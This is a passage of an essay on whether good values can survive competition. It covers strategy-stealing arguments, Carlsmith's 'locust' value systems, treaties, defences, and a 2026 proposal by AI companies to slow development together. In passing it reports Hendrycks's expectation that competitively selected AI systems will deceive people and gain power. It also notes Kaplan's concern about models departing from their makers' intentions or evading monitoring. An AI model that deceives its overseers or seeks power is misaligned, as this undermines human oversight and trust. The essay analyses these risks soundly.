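Even if a dishonest seller can beat an honest one, people with good values might not have to lose in the long run. They could gain power the same way their rivals do and then use it for something better, as Shulman's patient Eudaimonians do.

### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes the common view that evolution favours selfishness. He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers. If a rival wanted to fill the universe with copies of himself, an altruist would expand too, or join with others to stop him, and pursue her real aim later.

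History seems to contradict this, since animals and organizations that like growth for its own sake have done well. Christiano attributes their success to two limitations that may not last. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so evolution had to give them immediate drives. Parents also can't choose their children's values, and a foundation that hires new staff slowly drifts towards the values of whoever is available. If people could build successors that planned ahead and kept their makers' aims, selection would no longer favor one long-term aim over another.

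Competition would still favour patience. Patient investors end up with most of the wealth, as in Ramsey's model. Similarly, people who care what government looks like in a century will use their influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win today. The most influential values in a thousand years would therefore be those of people who had cared about what happened that far ahead.

Christiano expects these values to be mostly altruistic, because people who think about the far future tend to adopt views that others would praise and rarely want a large part of civilization's resources for themselves. He guesses that a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term wishes might be worse than his own ideal by a factor of 10, which would be a loss of nine-tenths of the value, but probably not by a factor of 1,000. However, patient people don't always have good values. Someone who wants to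 cover the galaxy in monuments to himself can also be patient.

Hanson later predicted that selection would make people want descendants above all, whereas Christiano's altruists would want descendants as a means to other ends. The two behave alike until they have to choose between more descendants and something else, so the disagreement matters most if the competition never ends and they have to keep making that choice.

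An early commenter on *Why might the future be good?* pointed out that its argument also depends on people building successors with stable values and altruistic aims before much more selection takes place. These successors would then have to survive alongside less careful minds, which might be more efficient. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won irreversibly, for example by killing everyone else. He thought people would more likely than not manage the transition, but put the chance below 90%.

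### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave the idea its usual name. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage.

The phrase comes from the mathematics of games. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method as if she were playing second, because an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

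In the standard illustration, an altruist competes with a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Both build factories, launch probes and defend their territory in the same way. They differ only after the contest, when the maximizer turns its galaxies into paperclips and the altruist fills its galaxies with happy people. If they start out equal, each can expect to get about half the universe.

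The argument can still hold when starting positions are unequal. Suppose altruists own 98% of the world's resources and the maximizer owns 2%. The altruists can divide into 49 groups, each as rich as the maximizer, and each group can copy the maximizer's strategy. If 50 equal contestants use the same strategy to compete for a fixed prize, each can expect 2% of it, so the altruists can expect to keep their 98%. The maximizer can't copy everything the altruists could do, because some strategies need more than 2% of the world's resources. So, as *The strategy-stealing assumption* puts it, a majority can steal strategies from a minority but not the other way around.

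Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default that helps people look for exceptions, and lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, if people can't make powerful AI pursue their aims, they can't use it to copy their rivals' strategies. Some agents could also win without gathering resources, such as by exploiting obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favour their values. The last item on the list concerns agents who care about something besides outcomes. Christiano says that if enough of these exceptions turned out to be real, people might stop treating the assumption as a default.

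Impatience is another problem. Suppose people and a patient AI each own half of the world's wealth, and the people spend half of theirs on themselves. They then have a quarter of the original total to the AI's half, so their share falls to a third. In the post, Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai replied in the comments that a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. The size of the loss depends on how much people spend early on. If they spent 99% of their half, their share would fall to about 1%.

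Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy they didn't understand. An AI that deferred to its owner's wishes would repeat the owner's mistakes, and a rival AI could exploit them. Christiano replied that the owner could ask the AI for influence useful for many purposes, and for continued control over it. The owner wouldn't need to understand each step but would have to trust the AI's judgement about what counted as control.

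More recently, Dai has used a small game to argue that strategy-stealing can fail even for agents who care only about outcomes. A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. Each gets 3 for winning and nothing if both lose. A, the more altruistic player, also gets 2 if B wins, while B gets nothing if A wins. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

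B would press the button, since pressing is worth 1.8 to B on average and passing only 1.5. So A can expect 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering. A surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. If A had got nothing from B's victory, A would have pressed the button. A is at a disadvantage because it would rather see B win than risk destroying the prize, and it can't copy B's indifference without changing its values.

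The argument about the 50 contestants doesn't apply here because it assumed a fixed prize. One participant thought the prize would be close to fixed in the real contest for people who care mainly about resources in the distant future, provided they had solved the problem of giving AI their aims. Dai pointed to wars, threats of mutual destruction and the burning of resources in a space race, all of which can shrink the total.

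### When AI does the work

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks the same question about goodness as a whole, which he takes to include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering and careful thought about what is good. He assumes that a good future needs powerful agents who are trying to make it good, though he grants this isn't obvious.

He distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Many people today work for their own benefit, so one person fills all three roles. But the roles can also be separate, as they are with the guard, and people might hire AI systems in much the same way.

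Carlsmith doesn't expect human workers to remain competitive once AI can do their jobs better, so any future that depended on their labour would need massive limits on competition. But people's values might still compete if everyone had an AI assistant that earned money, fought off rivals and brought back resources to spend. He calls this a strange picture with many problems, but uses it to ask whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

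Good values might be a competitive disadvantage for two reasons. The first is what researchers call an alignment tax, the extra effort needed to make an AI pursue good aims. It's easier to train a system to attract clicks than to do good, because clicks are easier to count. The second is that good aims limit what an AI can do to compete. An AI that perfectly shared its owner's refusal to lie couldn't lie to gain an advantage, however easy it was to train.

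Carlsmith thinks this second kind of disadvantage best explains why people find *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, frightening even if AI systems do what their owners want. The paper argues that people could lose control of the future without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and those that rely on people may lose to competitors that don't. The losses can also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws. The argument's main difficulty is explaining why people with capable and loyal AI assistants wouldn't notice and stop this. They might own too little by then, or fail to act together.

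In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI systems. Developers build many different systems, copy the features of successful ones and abandon the rest. Competing companies and armies will favour systems that can take over human jobs, and Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to deceive people and gain power. He suggests designing the systems' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is weakest in the step from selection to selfishness. People have bred dogs for friendliness, so the traits that spread depend on who does the selecting and how easily they can be fooled.

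### Why a treaty can't satisfy a locust

Shulman's Locusts were a single civilization, but Carlsmith uses the word for any value system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, which wants resources in order to make something, a locust wants to use them up and move on, so it may have an advantage that an altruist can't copy.

Suppose two civilizations each own a galaxy and compete for a third. Either can burn 30% of its home galaxy for extra speed. If only one does, it takes the whole third galaxy; otherwise they split it. An altruist or a paperclip maximizer values only what it has left to use, while a locust also values what it burns.

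| | Neither burns | Both burn |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Paperclip maximizer | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Locust | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Without a treaty, the altruist and the maximizer will both burn, because burning gains each of them half a galaxy and loses them only 0.3, whatever the other does. This race is negative-sum, so a treaty against burning would leave both better off. The locust gains nothing from such a treaty. If it cared only about how much it consumed in total, the altruist could still offer it as much as 0.3 of a galaxy to hold back. But a locust that wants to consume as fast as possible would rather burn now.

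An arms race with a locust that loves weapons has the same problem. Carlsmith notes that refusing to take part in an ordinary arms race can be admirable, since it may help both sides to stop. But this locust is unlikely to stop in return, because it values weapons for their own sake.

ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, a podcast interview from November 2025, compares contented gardeners with an industrial swarm. The gardeners could copy the swarm until they held secure territory, and then garden. Carlsmith worries about cases where this fails because the fastest way to expand would use up the land they wanted for gardens or require them to exploit workers. Even if the swarm were willing to negotiate, the gardeners would be in a weak position, because open conflict would hurt them more.

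The likelihood of locusts is a separate question. Carlsmith concedes that he is cheating a little by choosing the rival. The assumption could hold against every possible value system only if none had any advantage over good values, which would be surprising. But real competition may never produce the values that would win.

A member of the audience observed that no full locusts exist today, so people will first have to deal with partial ones. Carlsmith sees a gradual pressure towards full ones, because agents who begin to value money, power or growth for their own sake may get slightly more of them, and so gain on those who want them only as a means. Whether this pressure exists depends largely on how well the other agents plan. If an altruist already saves and expands as much as someone who values growth for its own sake, the altruist won't fall behind until growth requires sacrificing something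 the altruist wants to keep.

### Other handicaps, and some possible advantages

Good values may also restrict how their holders compete, since agents who refuse to lie, cheat or steal can't use strategies that depend on these things. The most efficient political system might involve suffering or tyranny. Carlsmith thinks the century or so of evidence from the success of liberal societies, which many people find reassuring, covers only a small part of the possible political strategies.

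Caring for vulnerable beings creates another weakness. A civilization that wants to keep biological humans alive has to protect their air, food and bodies, while a rival made up only of machines doesn't. People might have to live in sealed bunkers and avoid outside messages that could manipulate them. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others, whatever their merits.

Keeping values from changing also takes resources. Shulman showed that computers can detect copying errors with few resources, but it is harder for a group to let its successors learn while making sure they keep its aims. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip that work.

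Less reflective agents also save time, because they may never stop to consider whether they object to a strategy that causes suffering. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt called a race to launch space probes an important case, since it could disadvantage people who want to think before launching. Without rivals, a civilization able to reach galaxies 10 billion light-years away would lose less than a millionth of the volume it could reach by thinking for a thousand years. But if a rival left immediately from the same place and at the same speed, it would reach every galaxy a thousand years before the civilization that waited.

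Bad values can be handicaps too. An audience member pointed out that a rival might have its own rules, or its own weak members to protect, so the disadvantages could cancel out. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason for hope. He also doubts that competitiveness forms a single ranking. Values that lose in one setting may win in another, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

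Another questioner thought competition often rewards goodness, since firms in a market succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve people in proportion to their money, so they would do little for people who had lost most of theirs. He added in the ForeCast interview that capitalism depends on limits to violence, so it isn't an example of unrestrained competition.

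Carlsmith argues against the view that Bostrom called Panglossian by imagining a small fish that gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which could then give rise to a big fish that would eat the middle-sized one. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still have good reason to stop the process before it produces the big fish.

### What a locust world might contain

Carlsmith's locusts would have to be much cleverer than the insects, because they would need to build excellent spaceships and understand a great deal about the universe. A tumour also grows as fast as it can, but it kills its host and dies with it. When a questioner suggested that a clever agent might just release a mindless blight in each galaxy, Carlsmith replied that the blight would have to beat intelligent rivals and solve new problems. He didn't rule out such a blight where that competition was weak.

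Like Bostrom, Carlsmith leaves open whether minds this capable would have to be conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure, although it might arise whenever agents get what they want.

Beauty and love seem harder to save. Carlsmith doesn't find missiles very beautiful, and finds factories only slightly more so, which counts against the view that beauty is just good function, as in a gazelle. Competitors may need to cooperate, but this gives them no reason to be kind to those too weak to help them. Locusts might have other valuable things that nobody has thought of, but Carlsmith would expect this only if something connected those things with power, since any particular good is unlikely to arise by accident.

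A locust world could also be more varied than one full of paperclips. It would still have wars, but if no strategy dominated for long, it might resemble an ecosystem in which creatures keep adapting to one another. Carlsmith suggests that people might then feel about it as they feel about nature, which some find wonderful and others find full of suffering.

In the interview, Carlsmith argues that we couldn't rely on such clever minds to discover what is truly good and act on it, even if moral truths exist and motivate those who see them. If being wrong about one small area of mathematics somehow made people more powerful, strong enough selection would produce brilliant mathematicians who were wrong about that area. In the same way, selection could produce minds that misjudged what is good, or that understood it but barely cared. If competition ended early enough, the winners might still care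 somewhat about goodness and could then act on it.

### Limiting competition and the fear of doing so

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least by agents with locust-like values. People would have to prevent such agents from arising, or keep them from growing strong enough to outcompete everyone else. That could mean banning the creation of agents with certain values, or limiting space settlement, reproduction, technology or military power.

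These measures frighten him. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. People who support stronger control usually picture their favourite version of it, but they may instead get tyranny, stagnation or something like a guild that keeps newcomers out. Complete control might also be impossible, because selection acts on companies, ideas and habits as well as on civilizations.

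One audience member proposed allowing every set of values except the locusts'. Carlsmith thought this would make the problem much easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but he thought people would first have to check the other possible handicaps. Another audience member asked whether a civilization that had restrained itself would be helpless against alien locusts. Carlsmith accepted that it would lose or be drawn into an arms race, but guessed that life is so rare that the civilization would never meet any.

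By November, Carlsmith had become uneasy about the word "locust", which makes some agents sound like pests before their values have been considered. Agents may value growth to different degrees, and he wanted bargains to include as many of them as possible. If agents were rational and could make lasting commitments, they should be able to agree on a division of the future that each preferred to fighting. But he thought it far from obvious that such commitments are possible, especially while technology is still changing.

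He also doesn't want people to make their present values permanent. He thinks current morality is incoherent and badly applied, and that much of what people have learned came from competition and experiment that no one controlled. Any limits would therefore have to allow changes that might make people today uncomfortable, without leaving all of those changes to selection.

### How much the locusts could take

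Greenblatt questioned whether competition with locusts would waste as much as Carlsmith feared. He thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most kinds of space conflict, so doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. An argument in the same discussion was much like Hanson's in 2008, that attacking from far away takes so many resources that whoever arrives first can usually defend a place with a small part of theirs.

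The 20% figure assumes that almost all value is lost if attackers have the advantage and almost none if defenders do. But strong defences would protect locusts too. If locusts reached half the galaxies first, half the value would be lost even with perfect defences, and the expected loss would be 60%. If they reached only a hundredth, the expected loss would be about 21%. So the estimate also depends on locusts being rare or poor at the start, or on others stopping them before they expand.

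One commenter also objected to the 80%. The largest and most efficient structures in space might be unable to dodge incoming weapons. Their owners would then have to build smaller or less efficient ones, so defence would take a lot of resources even if nobody attacked. Another commenter warned that strong defences could protect a regime that tortured its inhabitants, because nobody outside could overthrow it.

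Greenblatt agreed that people would need serious precautions if defence turned out to be weak, and until they knew whether it was. He added that guarding territory can't remove the danger of vacuum decay. Physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state, and that the collapse would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If agents could trigger this, even a group with few resources could ruin the future for everyone else, unless it could be prevented everywhere.

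## 2020 to 2026: Norms, treaties and strong defences

People would have to agree on precautions against locusts, or someone would have to enforce them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, had already described the erosion of values as a problem for institutions. He worried first that AI developers who think they are in a winner-take-all race will cut corners on safety. He argued that the same pressure applies to any human value that gets in the way of competitive performance. Global competition may already be weakening privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies, which are his present-day examples. In the long run, competition could spread countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values. Dafoe called this "value erosion", and Assadi credits him with the term.

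Dafoe also explains why the usual ways of preventing harm may not work here. Misuse of a technology, or an accident with it, can usually be traced to someone who should have acted differently. But the combustion engine led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or group for those. Dafoe calls such dangers structural risks. A later interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast describes the pressure behind many of them, in which one group adopts something advantageous and the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

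Farming seems to have spread in much this way. Dates of the earliest farms suggest that it advanced across Europe by about a kilometre a year on average, or some 25 kilometres in a generation, so few foragers would have seen more than a small part of the change. Genetic evidence suggests that much of the advance came from farming families who moved and multiplied, not from foragers who decided to plant crops. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so a region that refused it couldn't have stopped the others from farming.

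### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which might prevent an evolutionary future. For the foragers, a world government could have banned farming. Strong multilateral coordination, in which independent groups make and enforce an agreement among themselves, could have done the same. With a strong defensive advantage, a band of foragers could have held its land against far more numerous farmers and ignored what they did.

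A world government might form if national elites gradually handed power to global institutions, or if one country outgrew all the others. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, roughly the share China and the United States each have now. If one of them grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 95% of the world economy after about 20 years. If several countries sped up together, the balance of power might hardly change.

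Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If someone puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 50%, the bound is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. The second and third figures have to be estimated assuming the earlier failures have happened. For example, states that couldn't form a common government may also trust each other too little to keep treaties.

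If the three chances are equal, each must be under about 22% for the bound to fall below 1%. Assadi argues that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without great confidence that at least one of the conditions will hold. He also allows for earlier disasters. If there is a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI before competition has run its course, the 15% falls to 12%.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much an effort to help could achieve. If diplomats raised the chance of strong coordination from 40% to 50%, the bound would fall from 15% to 12.5%. But Assadi notes that the more history is shaped by competition rather than deliberate decisions, the less anyone should expect from a deliberate decision to stop competition.

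All of this assumes that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, but there are reasons to doubt that. Competition can be too weak or too brief to have much effect. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and cheaper energy would probably help those countries compete. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. If, as Assadi suspects, they survive only because technology is changing too fast for selection to catch up, this assumption is more plausible for a distant future in which technology is stable than for the next century.

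The conditions are also matters of degree. In the earlier example, one group grows at 4% a year and another at 5%, so the slower group's relative size halves in about 72 years. A weak treaty that cut the gap to a tenth of a percentage point would lengthen that to about 730 years. Moderately good defences might protect the slower group during that time, so the treaty and the defences might be enough together even though neither is "strong".

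Someone who thinks the absence of all three conditions leads to an evolutionary future only 60% of the time should lower the 15% to 9%. But that future could also happen if one or more of the conditions held, since a world government might choose to let competition run and a treaty might restrain the wrong things. If it happened in a fifth of those cases, that would add 17 points, for a total of 26%. So the 15% is a floor only for people who think the absence of all three conditions always leads to an evolutionary future, and it isn't a best estimate for anyone.

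One could save the premise by counting anything that stops competition as strong coordination or strong defence. The premise would then be true by definition, but the three probabilities would be much harder to estimate.

### What has restrained competitors so far

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes many communities that protected shared resources without the state, which Hardin thought they needed. Assadi's main example is the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s they agreed to limit the number of fishing licences, and divided the water into numbered places far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting place and then moved one place along every day, so everybody had a turn at the best and worst places over the year.

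Suppose fishers take turns at the good places, where a catch is worth 20, and the poor ones, where it is worth 5. A fisher who takes a good place out of turn gains 15 but immediately meets the person whose turn it is, who would lose 15 and so has a strong reason to object. The rotation makes cheating obvious to the people it harms, so they don't need an outside inspector. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have also managed common land without the state for centuries.

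Ostrom compared arrangements for sharing a resource that lasted with others that failed. Where the rules lasted, people generally knew who could use the resource and where it ended. The rules suited local conditions, and the people bound by them could help change them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences. Members could settle disputes cheaply, governments let them make their own rules, and large schemes grew out of smaller ones.

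Great powers can meet some of these conditions because there are few of them and they watch each other closely, but Hanson's frontier meets almost none. The resource has no boundary that anyone can reach, new users keep appearing, and a colonist who takes an oasis out of turn has left before whoever was waiting for it arrives.

Norms among powerful people may have some of the same effects on a world scale. Assadi reports Hanson's argument that separate national elites are merging into one coordinated global elite, which could slowly turn into a kind of world government. Countries with very different politics have similar rules on human cloning, for example. People who break such norms can be punished. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

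But these are easy cases, because no country expects to overtake its rivals by cloning people or editing a few embryos. A norm against something that doubled economic growth would have to hold even after the first country to break it pulled ahead. The elites would also have to keep caring about the norm, and Assadi fears competition could make them stop.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a harder test, because companies were making money from the chemicals it restricted. These included CFCs, ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99% of the listed substances. The treaty also changed incentives. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones to switch, and companies found substitutes.

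Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists could detect the cheating by sampling air thousands of kilometres away, which isn't possible for a hidden weapon or a piece of software. Emissions then fell again. The treaty shows that countries can stop a negative-sum race, but nobody wanted CFCs for their own sake, so it is little evidence about selection among values.

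The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, or to put nuclear weapons into orbit. No country has openly done either, but for most of the time since, few could have gained much by it. There may now be money to make from mining in space, and the treaty doesn't settle whether a company can own what it mines. Since 2015, American law has allowed American companies to do so.

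The treaty also does not provide for inspecting satellites. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Any member can leave the treaty with a year's notice. Even perfect compliance would barely slow Hanson's race, because his colonists need to use an oasis only for a while and have no interest in owning it.

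### Why rivals fail to agree

War usually destroys things the two sides could have shared, so rational enemies should prefer a bargain. Assadi, following the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons they may not reach one: they have private information, and binding commitments are difficult to make.

Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If both know that A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chances at 80%, while B thinks they are 50%. A won't accept less than 70 and B won't accept less than 40, so no division of the territory will satisfy both.

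A could end the misunderstanding by revealing the weapon, but B might then find a way to defeat it. A state that wants to prove that its nuclear missiles would survive a surprise attack faces the same difficulty, because the proof may help an enemy find them.

Now suppose that A and B agree about their chances and A takes 60 peacefully. If the extra territory raises A's chances in a later war to 80%, B could then expect only 10 from fighting, so A could demand the rest. If B foresees this, and A cannot bind itself not to ask for more, B does better to fight at once for an expected 30.

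Both problems affected the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. Dafoe describes negotiations full of bluffs, espionage and misunderstandings. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, controlled the information about the weapons and the world's nuclear supplies, which allowed him to persuade officials in Washington that the United States would keep its monopoly for a long time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Dafoe concludes that detailed plans made years ahead will almost certainly fail, but that working on them prepares people to negotiate.

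Technology might reduce these obstacles. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that states might one day use such methods to share only the information needed for a negotiation. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could let leaders prove how determined they are.

Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries back their commitments to environmental treaties by depositing large sums in advance. A deposit works like the fine in the earlier arms race, where arming gains a state 2. If each state deposits 5 with a neutral party and inspectors catch half of all violations, a violator loses 2.5 on average, which is enough to deter arming. If inspectors catch only a third, the average loss is about 1.7, which is less than the gain from arming. Deposits also fail if the winner of the race could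 seize them.

Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreement. The rivals would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the design, and a 2015 programming contest suggests how hard that could be. In the contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to dismantle nuclear weapons and would use a detector to confirm that each warhead was real. Contestants had to write detector code that accepted fakes but looked honest to expert judges. The winning program changed how much of the data the detector analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead and a country could get credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

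Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid all this by reading each other's code. Assadi isn't convinced, because a system built like today's neural networks might understand its own workings no better than people understand their brains.

Agreement would also be easier if people came to want similar things. Some moral disputes may really be disputes about facts, which better research could settle. Greater wealth could help too, because a rich person usually gains less from another dollar than a poor person does, and so has less reason to risk everything in a fight. But the effect of wealth depends on how human desires work. Making a locust richer wouldn't make it more willing to compromise, because it never has enough.

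### AI companies that want to slow down together

The AI industry now faces several of these problems at once. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement describes a negative-sum race, at least as the signatories see it.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had already suggested that companies could adopt common limits based on "pretraining loss" and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, which developers train it to do before it learns to solve problems or follow instructions. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor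 its AI well enough.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of its rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, when developers reward it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

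A company could also easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on only the first stage of training would push companies towards the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its makers' intentions. He would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Some of these may be harder to disguise, but outsiders would still have to trust whoever measured them.

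Anthropic's own pause raises that question. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. Amodei's proposals would partly answer this objection. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants independent assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and thinks only a law can secure widespread compliance.

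An agreement among the companies may also be illegal. On 18 September, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks.

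The suit's general point is fair, whatever its legal merits. An agreement that leaves every competitor better off can still harm people who had no say in it. Firms that fix prices also escape a race they would all rather avoid, but their customers pay more. However, the plaintiffs would allow each company to slow down only on its own, and competition makes that the hardest remedy to carry out.

### Agreements between stars

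Distance is less of an obstacle to agreements between settled star systems than it may seem. Suppose two systems ten light-years apart have agreed not to arm, and each year they receive the payoffs from the earlier arms race: 10 each for mutual restraint, 12 for arming alone and 6 each once both have armed. If one system arms, the other sees it ten years later, and its response takes at least ten more years to have an effect. The system that armed first gains 2 a year for 20 years and then loses 4 a year, so its losses cancel its gains after another ten years.

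If both sides would stay armed forever after a betrayal, anyone who discounts the future by less than about 5.5% a year does better by keeping the agreement than by cheating. At a distance of 100 light-years, the threshold falls to about 0.55%. Patient agents could keep such an agreement, but people as impatient as today's investors probably couldn't.

This no longer holds if cheating wins something that later punishment can't take away. A colonist who breaks a speed limit on the frontier may never come within reach of the other parties again. Any agreement about the frontier therefore has to take effect before people leave, in what Hanson calls the crucial era. While everyone still lives around one star, messages take hours instead of years and each party can watch the others for launches.

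At present a fast launch would be very hard to hide. The fusion probe that Armstrong and Sandberg described weighs 15 tons at launch and leaves at 80% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 9 × 10^20 joules, roughly what humanity now uses in a year and a half. But the Sun gives off that much in about two millionths of a second. Once a cloud of solar collectors surrounds the Sun, the owner of a millionth of it could collect enough energy for a launch in a few seconds. A ban on early departures would be far easier to enforce if it began before anyone built power stations on that scale, or if it also covered their construction.

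Slow launches are easier to hide but matter less. Sending a probe of the same weight at 5% of light speed takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in a day. After 50 years the probe would be 2.5 light-years away, and a pursuer at 80% of light speed could catch it in a little over three years if someone had noticed it and knew where it was heading.

A temporary ban only requires its members to agree that nobody leaves yet, whereas a permanent agreement would have to settle who gets which galaxy and what to do there. Waiting a thousand years would lose very little of what they could eventually reach. Bostrom had suggested that a singleton should postpone expansion in this way. Without a singleton, the commitment problem returns, because a group whose share of the economy is shrinking will have less influence when the ban ends and may want to leave before then. The others could promise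 it a fixed share of the reachable galaxies, but it would need some reason to believe them.

An agreement made in one solar system also binds only that system's descendants. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problem will arise again whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

### Holding out without an agreement

Strong defences could protect unusual values even without any agreement. Assadi gives the example of the foragers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers from good land on every major continent, but for thousands of years they had no ships that could reach the most isolated islands. The islanders didn't need to know that farming existed, compete with it or sign a treaty about it.

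Their protection ended when navigation improved. Britain founded a lasting penal colony on the islands in 1858, and disease then killed most of the people who lived near it. The Sentinelese, on a smaller island, still live by foraging and drive visitors away with arrows. But arrows wouldn't stop a modern navy, and the Sentinelese now depend largely on a norm within a powerful state, India, which forbids outsiders to land.

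The strength a defence needs depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose attackers must spend ten times as much as defenders to win. If a community spends a tenth of its wealth on defence, an attacker must spend as much as the whole community is worth to defeat it. Anyone attacking to take that wealth would spend more than they gained, however rich they are.

A locust that likes to use up resources wouldn't count the spending on an attack as a loss, so a community must be able to withstand everything the locust can send. Even if it spent all its wealth on defence, the community in this example could hold out only against a rival up to ten times as rich. If the two began equally rich, and the community grew at 4% a year and the rival at 5%, the rival would pass that point after about 240 years. A hundredfold defensive advantage would last about 480 years. Growth must eventually stop, and the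 gap would then stop widening, but it might already be too wide for the community to defend itself.

A country can protect itself with threats instead of physical defences. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but the country has far more influence than that suggests because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. An invention could quickly remove this kind of protection. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others didn't, it might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer. The expansion of the universe may eventually provide more durable protection. In tens of billions of years, it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them, so each will be safe from the rest.

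A community can benefit from that only if it survives until then and still holds territory worth having. Assadi points out that people may need to give up a great deal of consumption now for rewards in the far future, and it is uncertain whether they would.

Defences against armies also don't keep out ideas or stop the people inside from competing with each other. Even a star system that nobody could invade would need a government, or something like the rules of the Alanya fishers, to limit copying at home.

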